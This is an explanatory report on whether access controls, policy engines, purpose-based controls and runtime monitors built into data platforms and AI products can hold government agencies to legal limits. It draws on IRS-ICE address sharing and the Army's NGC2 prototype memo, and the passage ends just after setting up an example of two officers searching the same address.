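# Can software built into an AI system enforce legal limits on how customers use it?

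## What is being asked, and the five conditions a built-in control must meet

Private companies sell government agencies much of the software they use to search records, identify faces and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A data platform joins records from many databases so that staff can search them together. A facial recognition system compares a photograph with a store of known faces. A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, can summarise files and find patterns in text. Laws restrict how agencies may use all of these tools. When critics warn of unlawful use, the companies often point to features built into the product, such as permission settings, screens where users enter a reason, logs of every search, and filters that block certain requests.

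It is unsettled whether such functions can hold an agency to the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the technical safeguards on general-purpose AI as useful but imperfect, and lists the lack of evidence about how well they work in real use as a key problem for policymakers. Part of the difficulty is that people who say software "enforces" a law mean several things by the word, and often don't say whom the software has to restrain.

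### The parties and the limits

The supplier is the company that makes or hosts the product. The customer is the organisation that deploys it, which in this report is usually a government agency. The user is the employee or contractor who operates it for the customer. When a police department buys a facial recognition system, the department is the customer and the detective who uploads a photograph is a user.

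Suppliers and their critics disagree about how to divide responsibility among these parties. Palantir, which supplies data platforms, has said of its customers that "these organisations define what can and cannot be done with their data". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes this statement in *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025) and regards it as an attempt to disclaim responsibility for how customers use the product.

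A legal limit is a restriction on use that comes from a statute, a regulation, a court order or a binding agreement. For example, a legislature may close tax records to other agencies except on listed conditions, or a court may order an agency to stop a practice. A data-sharing agreement between two agencies may limit what the recipient can do with the records, and a supplier's contract may forbid a use that no statute mentions. These sources overlap, and some documents that look like limits are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how a statute, an inter-agency agreement and court injunctions all address the US tax agency's sharing of home addresses with immigration authorities. An appeals court held that the agreement created no binding duties of its own.

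A built-in control is a feature of the product that blocks use, sets conditions on it or records it. A training course or staff handbook, by contrast, works only if people remember it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests putting legal rules into an AI model's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the permissions that determine which tools it may use.

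A hypothetical agency keeps the home addresses of several million residents on a supplier's data platform. A statute lets it use the addresses only to find people who are under a final removal order, meaning an order to leave the country that is no longer open to ordinary appeal. The statute also requires a supervisor to approve each search beforehand. An officer might break this law by looking up a former partner, or the agency's director might break it by giving staff a list of people who have no removal order and telling the supervisors to approve every search for them.

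### Three things called enforcement

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) points out that lawyers and computer scientists use "enforcement" differently. In law it usually means what officials do to end or punish a violation, while in computing it means preventing the violation.

In computing, enforcing a rule means preventing violations of it. Before the platform runs an address search, it sends the request to a program that checks it against written rules and returns "permit" or "deny". If the program returns "deny", the officer never sees the address.

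Such a program can prevent only what it has the power to stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides a system's actions into those that a mechanism can control and those that it can only observe. If an action it can only observe breaks the rule, the mechanism can detect the breach but cannot prevent it. The paper's clearest example is the passing of time. A mechanism can block logins for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it controls logins. But if its only power is to halt the system, it cannot guarantee delivery within three minutes of a request, because halting the system does not stop time from passing.

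Laws often set such deadlines. Suppose the address statute also required the agency to delete each address within thirty days of a person's departure. A control that could only block searches could not delete the address. Hublet and colleagues use a stronger design, in which the checking program can also cause actions. That program can delete records on time if the platform gives it a way to erase them.

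With detection, the platform lets the search run and records who made it, when and on what stated ground, and someone reads the record later. This can lead to discipline, a lawsuit or a change of practice, and the expectation of being caught may deter the next officer. It cannot undo the disclosure of the address to someone who has already read it.

The third thing is a contractual right to object. The supplier's contract forbids certain uses, and if the customer breaches it, the supplier may complain, suspend the service or end the agreement. The NYU Stern center wants Palantir's contracts to include such termination clauses, alongside monitoring and technical constraints. Unlike a control in the software, this right has no effect until the supplier learns of the breach and decides to act against a paying customer.

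Public statements tend to treat the three as one. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, about its contract with the US military, bases its assurance against mass domestic surveillance on a combination of the company's own safety systems, the contract's wording and existing law. The safety systems might prevent or detect such a use, and the contract gives OpenAI grounds to object to it. The law sets the limit but constrains nobody until someone applies it.

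### The officer and the agency

Computer security developed around the problem of untrustworthy users. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* describes a 1972 US Air Force study of what kind of computer system could guarantee security even if its users were hostile. The answer was the reference monitor, a checkpoint that intercepts every attempt to reach protected data, is tamper-proof, and is small enough to test thoroughly. The design assumes that the organisation running the computer wants the security rules enforced.

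Many commercial controls are built on that assumption. Palantir (2024), for example, describes permissions and prompts that the customer's own administrators configure, and logs that the customer can use to hold its users to account under its own policies. This arrangement is sensible against the officer who looks up a former partner, because the agency gains nothing from the search and has good reason to stop it.

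With the director's list, the agency itself now wants the forbidden searches to run, and an officer who runs them is obeying orders. Real breaches can take this form. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld an injunction against an address-sharing procedure that the tax agency itself had adopted. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes the judgment's description of the procedure, which "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". A control that caught every employee who strayed from that procedure would have helped the agency carry it out.

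Privacy law has a similar split. The privacy scholar Omer Tene, introducing an article he wrote with Claudia Diaz and Seda Gürses, contrasts two views of the data controller, the organisation that decides how to use personal data. In information privacy law it is the hero, a steward to whom people entrust their records, while in constitutional privacy it is the villain, and people need protection from it.

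So a control's success at stopping wayward employees is weak evidence that it would restrain the agency itself. The two cases still overlap, because an agency is made up of many people, some of whom will resist an unlawful order. If a control forces the director to ask a supervisor for a false approval, or an administrator to change a setting, it creates witnesses and a paper trail. How much this helps depends on whether anyone outside the agency ever sees the trail.

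### The five conditions

The claim that software enforces a legal limit is really five claims. The limit must be statable, visible, covered, answered and protected.

A limit is statable if someone can write it as a test with a yes-or-no result. Much of the address statute passes. In a simplified form of the notation that Hublet and colleagues use, it might read:

```
ALWAYS, for every search s, officer u and person p:
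   search(s, u, p) IMPLIES
      orderInForce(p) AND ONCE approvedBySupervisor(s, u, p)
```

ONCE means "at some moment up to now", so the approval may come before the search. The court order needs different treatment, because if the rule required only that a court had ONCE issued an order, the platform would keep permitting searches after the court cancelled the order.

Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to notice. Hublet and colleagues examined an existing translation of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into formal logic. One article requires an organisation that relies on a person's consent to be able to prove that the person gave it. Legal experts had helped check the translation of this article, but the check missed an error. Read literally, the translation required proof only when the person consented at the very moment of processing. Adding ONCE fixed the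 timing, but no legal experts took part in the repair, so the new version may still not capture the law in full.

A test can also be too strict. Basin and colleagues require that a mechanism stop every execution that breaks the rule and leave alone every execution that complies. A platform that refused all address searches would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would also block lawful searches. An agency in a hurry is more tempted to make the test too lenient. The Congressional Research Service reports that the tax agency's matching procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, although the statute required the taxpayer's address.

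The formula above also omits the statute's requirement that the agency use an address *only to find* the person. An officer uses the address after the search, and a program that monitors a system step by step cannot base its decisions on steps that have not happened yet (Schneider, *Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000).

Visibility concerns whether the platform has the facts the test needs. It can apply `orderInForce` only if it has current information from the immigration courts. If the officer types in an order number and nothing compares it with the court's records, the platform is only checking what the officer claims. Similarly, the platform can record that someone clicked "approve" from a supervisor's account, but not whether the supervisor read the file. Hublet and colleagues separately require the system to accurately report every action the rule mentions to the checking program,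 in terms precise enough to match the legal definitions.

A control covers a rule when every route to the forbidden act passes through the control. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if the designers have found every way the system can send a message, and some of those may be deep in the software. An agency also has routes outside the software. A technician can query the database directly, an analyst can export ten thousand addresses to a spreadsheet during one approved task, and a partner agency may hold a copy of the data on a platform with no such rule. Every search on the original platform could comply with the rule as coded while unlawful searches took place elsewhere.

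The fourth condition, answered, means that someone independent of the party under the limit learns of breaches and can act on them. A manager or an internal investigator may be independent enough when the limit is on the officer, but a limit on the agency needs an outsider with power over it, such as a court, or an inspector or regulator whom the director cannot dismiss. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that lack real enforcement and so lend a system legitimacy without constraining it. The study compared six AI systems used by governments, in countries from the United States and the Netherlands to Russia and China, and found that centralised systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. It relied on public sources and looked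 for features that enable abuse, leaving features that might restrain it for later work. It is good evidence that safeguards can be symbolic in democracies as well as autocracies, but provides little evidence of how often they are.

Finally, protection requires that the party under the limit cannot change the control, switch it off or move to a system without it. In Schneider's technical version, the monitored system must be unable to write to the rules or memory of the mechanism that monitors it. In an agency, people can make such changes. Basin and colleagues note that most enforcement mechanisms can observe but not control the granting of roles and permissions, and this is a weak point of the address rule. If an administrator gives every officer the role of supervisor, officers can approve one another's searches, and the formula will permit a search for anyone with an order in force even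 if no real supervisor has reviewed the case. The agency could also move the addresses to another supplier's product. An ordinary officer can do neither, but the director can order both unless someone outside the agency holds the settings and the data.

Prevention needs four of the conditions (statable, visible, covered and protected), because if all four held perfectly, there would be no breach for anyone to answer for. Detection depends on the remaining condition, because a record changes nothing unless an independent person reads it. The limit can be stated more loosely for detection, since a person can judge afterwards whether an officer used an address "only to find" someone. But the record must still include the relevant facts, and the agency must not be able to edit it. A supplier's contractual right also depends on information. OpenAI says that running its models in its own cloud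 lets it verify that the military respects the agreed limits, whereas a supplier whose product runs on the customer's closed network may have to take the customer's word.

In the invented agency, a working link to the court's records would block the officer's search for a former partner, because the partner has no removal order. It would also block the director's list on the first attempt. The director could then tell the platform's administrators to accept the agency's own list instead of the court's records. Whether they could do so depends on who controls that setting.

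## Access controls and policy engines: writing a legal limit as a rule

Before the platform can block an officer's search for a former partner, someone has to turn the address statute into a rule that software can check. Such a rule usually goes in the product's access control, the part that decides which users may see or do what. In *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025) explain that access control refuses a request unless a written rule allows that person to take that action on that piece of data.

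### Roles, attributes and labels

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each employee one or more roles, such as clerk, officer or supervisor, and attaches permissions to each role. When an officer moves to the payroll office, the administrator changes one entry and the officer can no longer open the addresses. The method is simple and common, but coarse. The officer role gives access to either the whole address file or none of it, while under the statute the same officer may see one resident's address but not another's.

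Attribute-based access control can make that distinction, because its rules compare facts about the user, the data and the circumstances. The user's role is one of these attributes. Other typical ones are the user's security clearance and the confidentiality level of the data. An agency could add the officer's district, the status of the resident's case, or the officer's declared purpose, although the software cannot verify that purpose.

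These rules depend on attributes of the data, which administrators add as labels. A label on a row might mark one resident's whole record as sealed, and a label on a column might mark every home address as restricted. Palantir says administrators can attach such labels as data enters its platforms, down to a single cell of a table, and that the labels follow the data into later copies and analyses on the same platform. Otherwise, an analyst could copy a restricted column into a new table, and the copy would be unrestricted.

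Someone also has to label the data correctly. Palantir offers a scanner that searches a customer's data for anything the customer has defined as sensitive. NSA's *Data Pillar*, guidance for US defence bodies, calls for algorithms to map data for labelling and for a governing body to oversee the work. If a home address is in a free-text "notes" column that nobody labelled, the engine will apply the wrong rule to it, and the engine's own records won't show the error.

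### One request through a policy engine

A policy engine is the program that compares a request with the rules. Many products follow a standard called XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), which separates the program that decides from the program that acts on the decision. A search for one resident's address would go like this:

1. The officer clicks on the record. An enforcement point, which is code placed between users and the data, holds the click and sends the engine a request naming the officer, the action and the record.
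2. The engine fetches the attributes that its rules mention. It might take the officer's role from the staff directory, the status of the removal order from the case table and the approval from the supervisors' queue.
3. The engine evaluates the rules against those attributes.
4. It returns "permit" or "deny".
5. The enforcement point shows the address or withholds it.

A separate policy engine lets a lawyer and an engineer amend one rule without changing the rest of the platform. Van Binsbergen and colleagues observe that organisations usually convert their policies into software by hand and have to reprogram the software when a policy changes, which is expensive and error-prone.

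Enforcement depends partly on two settings. The first determines what happens when the engine cannot fetch an attribute, for example because the link to the court is down. A cautious agency denies the request, but an agency in a hurry may permit it. The second determines whether a denial or a permission prevails when two rules conflict, and XACML lets the administrator choose. If permissions prevail, the director in the invented agency could bypass the address rule without changing it, by adding a second rule that permits every search by a "special task force".

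### Three searches under the address rule

Written out for an engine, with the roles added, the earlier formula for the address statute might become:

```
RULE view_address
  PERMIT officer u to view the address of person p IF
        u.role = "removal officer"
    AND p.removal_order = "in force"
    AND there is an approval a for (u, p)
    AND a.approver.role = "supervisor"
    AND a.approver is not u
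  OTHERWISE DENY
```

The last condition stops supervisors who also hold the officer role from approving their own searches. Suppose the platform copies the court's records every Sunday night. On Wednesday, an officer searches for three residents, Adel, Bruna and Celine, and a supervisor has approved all three searches. Adel is under a final removal order, Bruna has never had one, and Celine had one until the court cancelled it on Monday.

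| | Adel | Bruna | Celine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's role | removal officer | removal officer | removal officer |
| Supervisor's approval | yes | yes | yes |
| Order, according to the platform | in force | none | in force |
| Order, according to the court | in force | none | cancelled on Monday |
| Engine's answer | permit | deny | permit |
| Lawful under the statute? | yes | no | no |

The engine evaluated the rule correctly in Celine's case on the facts it had, and its record of her search looks exactly like its record of Adel's. An inspector who checked only whether the engine had followed the rule would pass both searches.

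Van Binsbergen and colleagues call the system's technical go-ahead an "authorisation" and the legal entitlement a "permission". In their ideal system, the two always coincide. Celine's case is an authorisation without a permission. The reverse also happens. If a court restored an order on Monday, the platform would refuse lawful searches until Sunday, and officers who meet such refusals soon look for a way round them.

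The agency could shrink the gap by querying the court at each search, or by adding a condition that denies any search when the order status is more than a day old. Another remedy is usage control, which keeps checking the rules after access has begun. Conventional access control checks them only once, just before the user gets the data. In some usage-control designs, the system evaluates the rule again when an attribute changes and can withdraw access. If the court's cancellation reached the platform while Celine's file was open, the file would close, though the officer might already have written the address down.

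Real agencies exchange fields similar to those in the invented Celine example. Accounting Today's *IRS can only give ICE tax data in deportation, criminal cases* describes the 2025 agreement under which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) requests addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ICE must supply each person's name, address and deportation order date. A computer can easily check the date, but the date shows only that an order once existed.

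### Bright lines and standards

The address rule was fairly easy to write because most of the statute consists of what lawyers call bright-line rules, which depend on facts that two careful people would normally agree on, such as whether the retention date has passed, whether a supervisor approved the search or whether the user belongs to a named unit. A standard instead requires a judgement on all the circumstances. For example, privacy laws often allow a use of data only if it is "necessary" for some aim and "proportionate" to it, and US police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly in the street.

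Legislators choose standards because they cannot list every case in advance. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to a crime, and courts weigh those facts together. Carrying a crowbar is unremarkable near a building site at noon but suspicious behind a jeweller's shop at three in the morning. "Necessary" is even harder for software to apply because it depends on what else the officer could have done. A search may be unnecessary because a phone call would have settled the matter, but the platform has no field for alternatives the officer didn't try.

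An engineer can replace the standard of reasonable suspicion with a proxy. For example, the platform might permit a search if the officer ticks at least two of seven listed indicators. Some officers will then tick two boxes without real grounds for suspicion, and the platform will refuse an officer who has only one overwhelming fact. The engine enforces the list, but a court that later hears the case will still ask whether the officer had reasonable suspicion. The proxy can be worth having if everyone remembers that it is not the legal standard.

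Many legal limits combine facts a computer can check with questions that require judgment. It is a crime to "willfully fail or refuse" to leave within 90 days of a final removal order, according to the American Immigration Council's summary of the offense that ICE's requests mainly concern. A computer can count the 90 days, but whether someone stayed "willfully" depends on why they stayed, and a person too ill to travel may not have done so. The agencies' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) replaces that question with a statement that the Department of Homeland Security "has represented" that each person is under criminal investigation. A platform could easily code that statement as a yes-or-no field, but it would then be checking only whether one agency had told another that the standard was met.

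The IRS's handling of these requests is a useful real example because the statute contains both bright-line rules and a standard, and the agency had trouble with both. According to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows*, a request needs the person's name, taxpayer number and address, a justification, and approval from the head of the requesting agency. Software can test whether each item is present, though the presence of a justification is little evidence that it is adequate. The agencies' *Implementing Agreement for the Memorandum of Understanding for the Exchange of Information* (2025) included address information among the details ICE would send.

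ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. FedScoop reports that the IRS used a computer script to compare ICE's file with its own records. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and for 42,695 of them it matched only the name and taxpayer number, not the address ICE had supplied. Some of the address fields contained the words "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures had a defect of this sort, which would be at most about 2,400 people. The judge, however, wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", because it had released all those addresses without first establishing that ICE's request included the taxpayer's address, a check that a programmer could have added to the script in a few lines.

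A different dispute arose over the standard in the same statute, which lets the IRS disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation or proceeding. The government told the judge that a single ICE employee had received the roughly 47,000 responses, and argued that an official could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data. The district court read the words narrowly, to exclude someone who merely passes information along. In September 2026 the appeals court agreed that the procedure probably broke this requirement as well.

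An engineer could now write a closer test. The platform might release an address only to an investigator named on that person's case file, and refuse any investigator assigned to more than fifty open cases. The fifty-case limit would have blocked one employee who was assigned 47,000. But the engineer would have chosen that limit, and no court has approved it. Before the judges ruled, the government's lawyers could in good faith have given the engineer a much looser reading of the law. Writing a legal standard as a rule requires choosing an interpretation, and an agency that pays for the software will usually make that choice.

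### Coding part of the law and leaving the rest to people

In *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be "Hardcoded"* (2014), the legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes concluded from difficulties like these that a duty to build privacy into systems should not be taken to mean embedding the law's requirements in the software itself. The European Union was then drafting the GDPR, which included a duty to build in privacy from the design stage, and an extreme reading would have required such embedding. Koops and Leenes thought it more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems.

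The GDPR's text gives their position plenty of support. It is full of imprecise terms, such as "incompatible" when comparing a new purpose with the original one, and of provisions that apply only in particular situations, such as the extra rules for sensitive categories of data. Organisations also have to reassess periodically whether their processing is still lawful. A program with one answer written into its code would eventually stop matching the law, even if it was correct at first.

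Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept the difficulty and offer a way to work with it. In their system, engineers code only the parts of the law that are the same in every case, such as the rule that a legal obligation can be a ground for processing personal data. A privacy expert then makes the judgements that depend on the case, such as which ground applies and whether the organisation has told people about the purpose. The paper calls these judgements qualifications. The software combines the coded rules with the expert's answers and tries to construct an argument that the processing is lawful. If it succeeds, it issues an authorisation to the access control system; otherwise, the expert has to reconsider the analysis. The system records each qualification and cancels it after a time, so that somebody has to reassess it.

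This answers much of the objection about hardcoding, because a person decides what the open terms mean once the facts of the case are known. It also leaves a written record of who judged what, which a bare "permit" does not. However, the design doesn't cover a whole privacy law. The paper works through only purpose limitation and the grounds for lawful processing, and it leaves how experts would interact with the system to future work.

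Whether the human part is reliable depends on how many names the expert must review and who employs the expert. The IRS handles about 30,000 requests of this kind in a typical year, according to Bloomberg Government. If an expert spent only five minutes on each of ICE's 1.28 million names, the work would take one person more than fifty years of full-time labour. An agency facing that workload will be tempted to let the expert enter one qualification for the entire file. The expert also normally works for the agency, so in the case of the director's list, the expert's superior wants a particular answer.

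### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor cannot enforce some rules, even when they are precise. Schneider studied a large family of monitors that includes most firewalls and operating-system protections. A monitor in this family sees only the steps a system has taken so far, and it can respond only by halting the system when the next step would break the rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

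Call one complete sequence of steps a run, and let P be the test that decides whether a run obeys the rule. For the rule to be a safety property, three things must be true:

```
(1) P judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.

(2) If a finite run t breaks the rule,
    then t followed by any further steps also breaks it.

(3) If a run r breaks the rule,
    then some finite opening part of r already breaks it.
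```

Condition (2) means that a breach cannot be repaired later, and condition (3) means that every breach becomes apparent at a definite moment. A monitor needs both because it must decide immediately, using only what it has observed so far.

"No officer may view an address before a supervisor approves the search" meets all three. The breach happens at the instant of the unapproved viewing, and a later approval does not undo it. Schneider describes the monitor for a rule like this as a small machine that moves between states as events occur:

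```
WAITING   -- supervisor approves -->   APPROVED
APPROVED  -- officer views address --> APPROVED
APPROVED  -- court cancels order -->   WAITING

WAITING   -- officer views address --> no move exists, so the monitor halts
```

Privacy laws commonly require, in some form, that an agency tell each person that it has looked up their address. Suppose the law sets no deadline, and a run ends just after the officer views the address, before any letter has gone out. If this run counts as a breach, condition (2) fails, because a letter next week would repair it. If it doesn't count as a breach, condition (3) fails, because a run in which the letter never comes breaks the rule, but not at any particular moment. The monitor therefore never reaches a point at which halting the run is justified.

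In Schneider's example, a monitor can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver what the customer bought, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. The agency could similarly block an officer's further searches until the last person's letter has gone out. That rule is a safety property and probably a good incentive, but it differs from the one in the statute, and an officer who needs no more searches could leave the last letter unsent.

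A deadline makes a breach easier to detect, because the breach occurs on a specific day, but a control that can only halt actions cannot stop time from passing. Schneider noticed that counting steps instead of seconds removes this obstacle. A monitor can enforce "before the officer's next ten searches" but not "within ten days", because it controls the searches.

Condition (1) rules out another sort of legal limit. Suppose a law forbids the platform to reveal whether a resident has a sealed court record, and the platform returns "no result" for residents who do and a normal page for everyone else. Each answer looks harmless on its own, but the difference between them reveals who has a sealed record, so a monitor that examines one run at a time cannot detect the leak. It could prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as returning "no result" for every resident, but that would also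 block many lawful searches.

Schneider's result limits what this kind of monitor can enforce, but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will succeed within that limit. Even a flawless monitor would allow Celine's search, because the monitor's input was wrong. Schneider also shows that when several such monitors run side by side, the system obeys all their rules, since any one of them can halt it. This could help restrain the agency as well as its staff. The agency's platform could check roles and approvals while a separate engine, run by the court, checked whether the order still stood. If every search had to pass both, the director could not weaken the court's check by loosening the platform's rules. The arrangement would still fail if someone could get the addresses another way.

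### The Army's command prototype

These controls work only if someone has switched the rules on. In the autumn of 2025, a leaked US Army memo described a system in which, for a time, no one had switched them on.

The Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which gives commanders and soldiers a shared digital picture of the battlefield. One layer of NGC2 is a common source of data that feeds many applications, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Pooling data makes access control more important, because a single login could in principle open everything in the pool. In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a US$100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

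Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the memo's central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or operational need, and the system kept no log of what users did. In the terms used above, the prototype checked only whether someone was a user.

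The memo also criticised third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious code flaws, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli recommended treating the system as "very high risk". Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, adds that Chiulli saw an apparent rush to add capabilities to the system without real oversight, and warned of insider threats as well as outside attacks.

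Neither the Army nor the companies said the memo was wrong about the early prototype. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army and the supplier sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which leaves open how the combined system behaved.

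The most informative reply came from Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he describes the fix: "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". Lattice is Anduril's software platform, and the initial prototype had not included those features. If this is right, the flaw was quick to fix and the product was better than the memo made it sound. It also means a customer could own a product with working access controls and run it without them, so a supplier's list of features is poor evidence of what a particular deployment blocks.

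The episode involved a prototype under test, and the Reuters report mentions no misuse of data. The Army had nothing to gain from letting a private read files meant for a general. It wanted these controls, yet its evaluators still received a version of the system without them. An agency that found the controls inconvenient would have less reason to add them quickly.

Most of the public evidence that NGC2 now controls who sees what consists of assurances. An undated Army article, *Accelerating Transformation*, lists "data access control" among the concerns the service was still working on. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials describe code scans for every application and an incident during testing in which monitoring tools automatically isolated a program that was behaving oddly. Those measures protect the system against bad software but don't control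 whether a given soldier can open a given file. Even so, in June 2026 the Army made Lattice and Palantir's Foundry part of the system's common data baseline, and in October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

The memo does not seem to have hurt its author's career, since the U.S. Army later listed him as acting chief information officer. But Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said, "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business", and that officials should have raised the matter in a conversation with the right people. A conversation may well fix a fault faster, but it would have left no document to leak, and people outside the Army learned from the leak that the controls had been off.

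## Purpose limitation: whether software can tell why data is used

The agency's engineers wrote a rule for the address statute that checks roles, approvals and removal orders but leaves out the requirement that officers use an address only to find the person. That requirement is a purpose limitation, a rule that ties the use of data to the reason someone collected or released it. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) traces such rules to the earliest data protection laws of the 1970s.

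Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it later "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Police forces in the European Union follow a parallel directive with a similar rule. A new purpose may differ from the old one if the two are compatible. To judge compatibility under the GDPR, organisations must consider, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect the people concerned. Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave this judgement to a human expert.

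Access control depends on who wants which record. A purpose limitation also depends on why they want it, and databases have no field for that. An officer may lawfully open a record on Monday and break the law by opening it again on Tuesday for a different purpose, even though the officer's role, the record and the approval are unchanged.

### Attaching purposes to data

Purpose-based access control tries to add purpose to the rules that decide who can use which data. It grew out of "Hippocratic databases", a research proposal of the early 2000s named after the physicians' oath, in which the database would keep track of what each piece of personal data was for. In 2005, Byun and colleagues were among the first to model the idea formally, and they built a prototype for the Oracle database.

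In the invented agency it would work as follows. The agency first arranges its purposes in a tree, with narrower purposes under broader ones:

```
immigration enforcement
   removal
      find the person
      arrange travel
   workplace inspection
   statistics
```

An administrator then attaches two lists to the address column. The allowed list contains "removal". The prohibited list contains "arrange travel", because the clerk who books flights has no need of a home address. An officer who wants an address picks a purpose from the tree, and the engine applies the test that Wolf and colleagues set out:

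```
PERMIT IF the declared purpose, or one above it, is on the allowed list
      AND neither it nor any purpose above it is on the prohibited list
```

"Find the person" passes because it falls under "removal", which is on the allowed list. "Arrange travel" also falls under "removal", but the prohibited list blocks it. "Workplace inspection" fails because neither it nor "immigration enforcement", which it falls under, is on the allowed list.

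The tree saves a lot of labelling because a broad entry covers everything beneath it. It also gives considerable power to whoever maintains it. An official could let inspectors open every address on the platform by moving "workplace inspection" under "removal", without changing any labels.

The engine can check whether an officer may declare a given purpose. In Byun's model, administrators authorise each user for particular purposes, so a payroll clerk could not pick "find the person". The check does not stop a removal officer who picks an authorised purpose but wants the address for something else.

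Later work has added the check in more places without solving that problem. Wolf and colleagues built it into a message broker, a program that passes data between systems, so that a car-sharing company could release a driver's trips for billing but not for advertising. The receiving system still declares its own purpose, and the broker accepts that declaration without verifying it.

### An action belongs to a plan

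All these methods require someone to have already determined what each action is for. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) objected in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that earlier researchers had offered no way to determine this except intuition. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

In one example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays with a new technique. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to the practice. US health privacy law permits this if the purpose is treatment. But the physician also profits from the referral, so the hospital's auditor wants to know whether the record was sent for treatment or for profit.

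Whether the referral was for treatment depends partly on whether it contributed anything. If the X-ray already showed the problem, the physician could have reached a diagnosis without the referral, so it was redundant and not for treatment. But a referral can be for treatment without being necessary. When either of two specialists could settle a diagnosis, neither is strictly necessary, yet sending the record to one of them is plainly for diagnosis. An action can also be for a purpose it fails to achieve, as when the specialist's test finds nothing.

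To apply the definition, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of the states a case can be in, the actions open to the physician, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward that measures how well an action serves the purpose in question. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of following a plan from a given state is then:

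```
V(state) = reward for the action the plan chooses there
           + γ × (average of V over the states that may follow,
                  weighted by their probabilities)
```

Someone who cares only about treatment follows a plan with the highest possible V. The auditor works out every such plan, discards those with redundant steps, and compares the rest with the hospital's log.

In the worked example, the physician can make a diagnosis straight from the X-ray nine times in ten. Otherwise the record must go to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12. The paper leaves γ open, but if it is 0.9, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, counted from the X-ray. A referral after a clear X-ray delays the diagnosis by a step and lowers its value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. Nobody who planned only for treatment would make that referral, so if the log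 contains one, the auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

After an unclear X-ray, the referral is part of the best treatment plan, but it also earns the physician a fee. The log is consistent with both aims, so the physician has what the paper calls "tenable deniability".

What an auditor can infer therefore depends on how the rule is phrased:

| Rule | No plan for that purpose fits the log | Some plan for that purpose fits the log |
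|---|---|---|
| Use the record *only for* treatment | the physician broke the rule | undecided |
| Do *not* use the record *for* profit | the physician obeyed the rule | undecided |

Most purpose limitations on government data allow its use only for a stated purpose. A log can sometimes prove that such a limit was violated, but it can hardly ever prove compliance. Tschantz and colleagues call proof of compliance practically impossible, because in any realistic case some other purpose would have led to the same actions. They think this matters little, since a physician whose log fits the treatment plan is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That reasoning is fair for a hospital referral, but it is less reassuring when the harm comes after the last logged action, as it usually does when someone looks up an address.

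### Two officers and one address

Farah and Goran both work in the agency's removal unit. On the same morning, both search for Adel, who is under a final removal order. A supervisor has approved both searches, and both officers declare the purpose "find the person". Farah drives to Adel's address to carry out the order, while Goran sends the address to a friend Adel owes money to.

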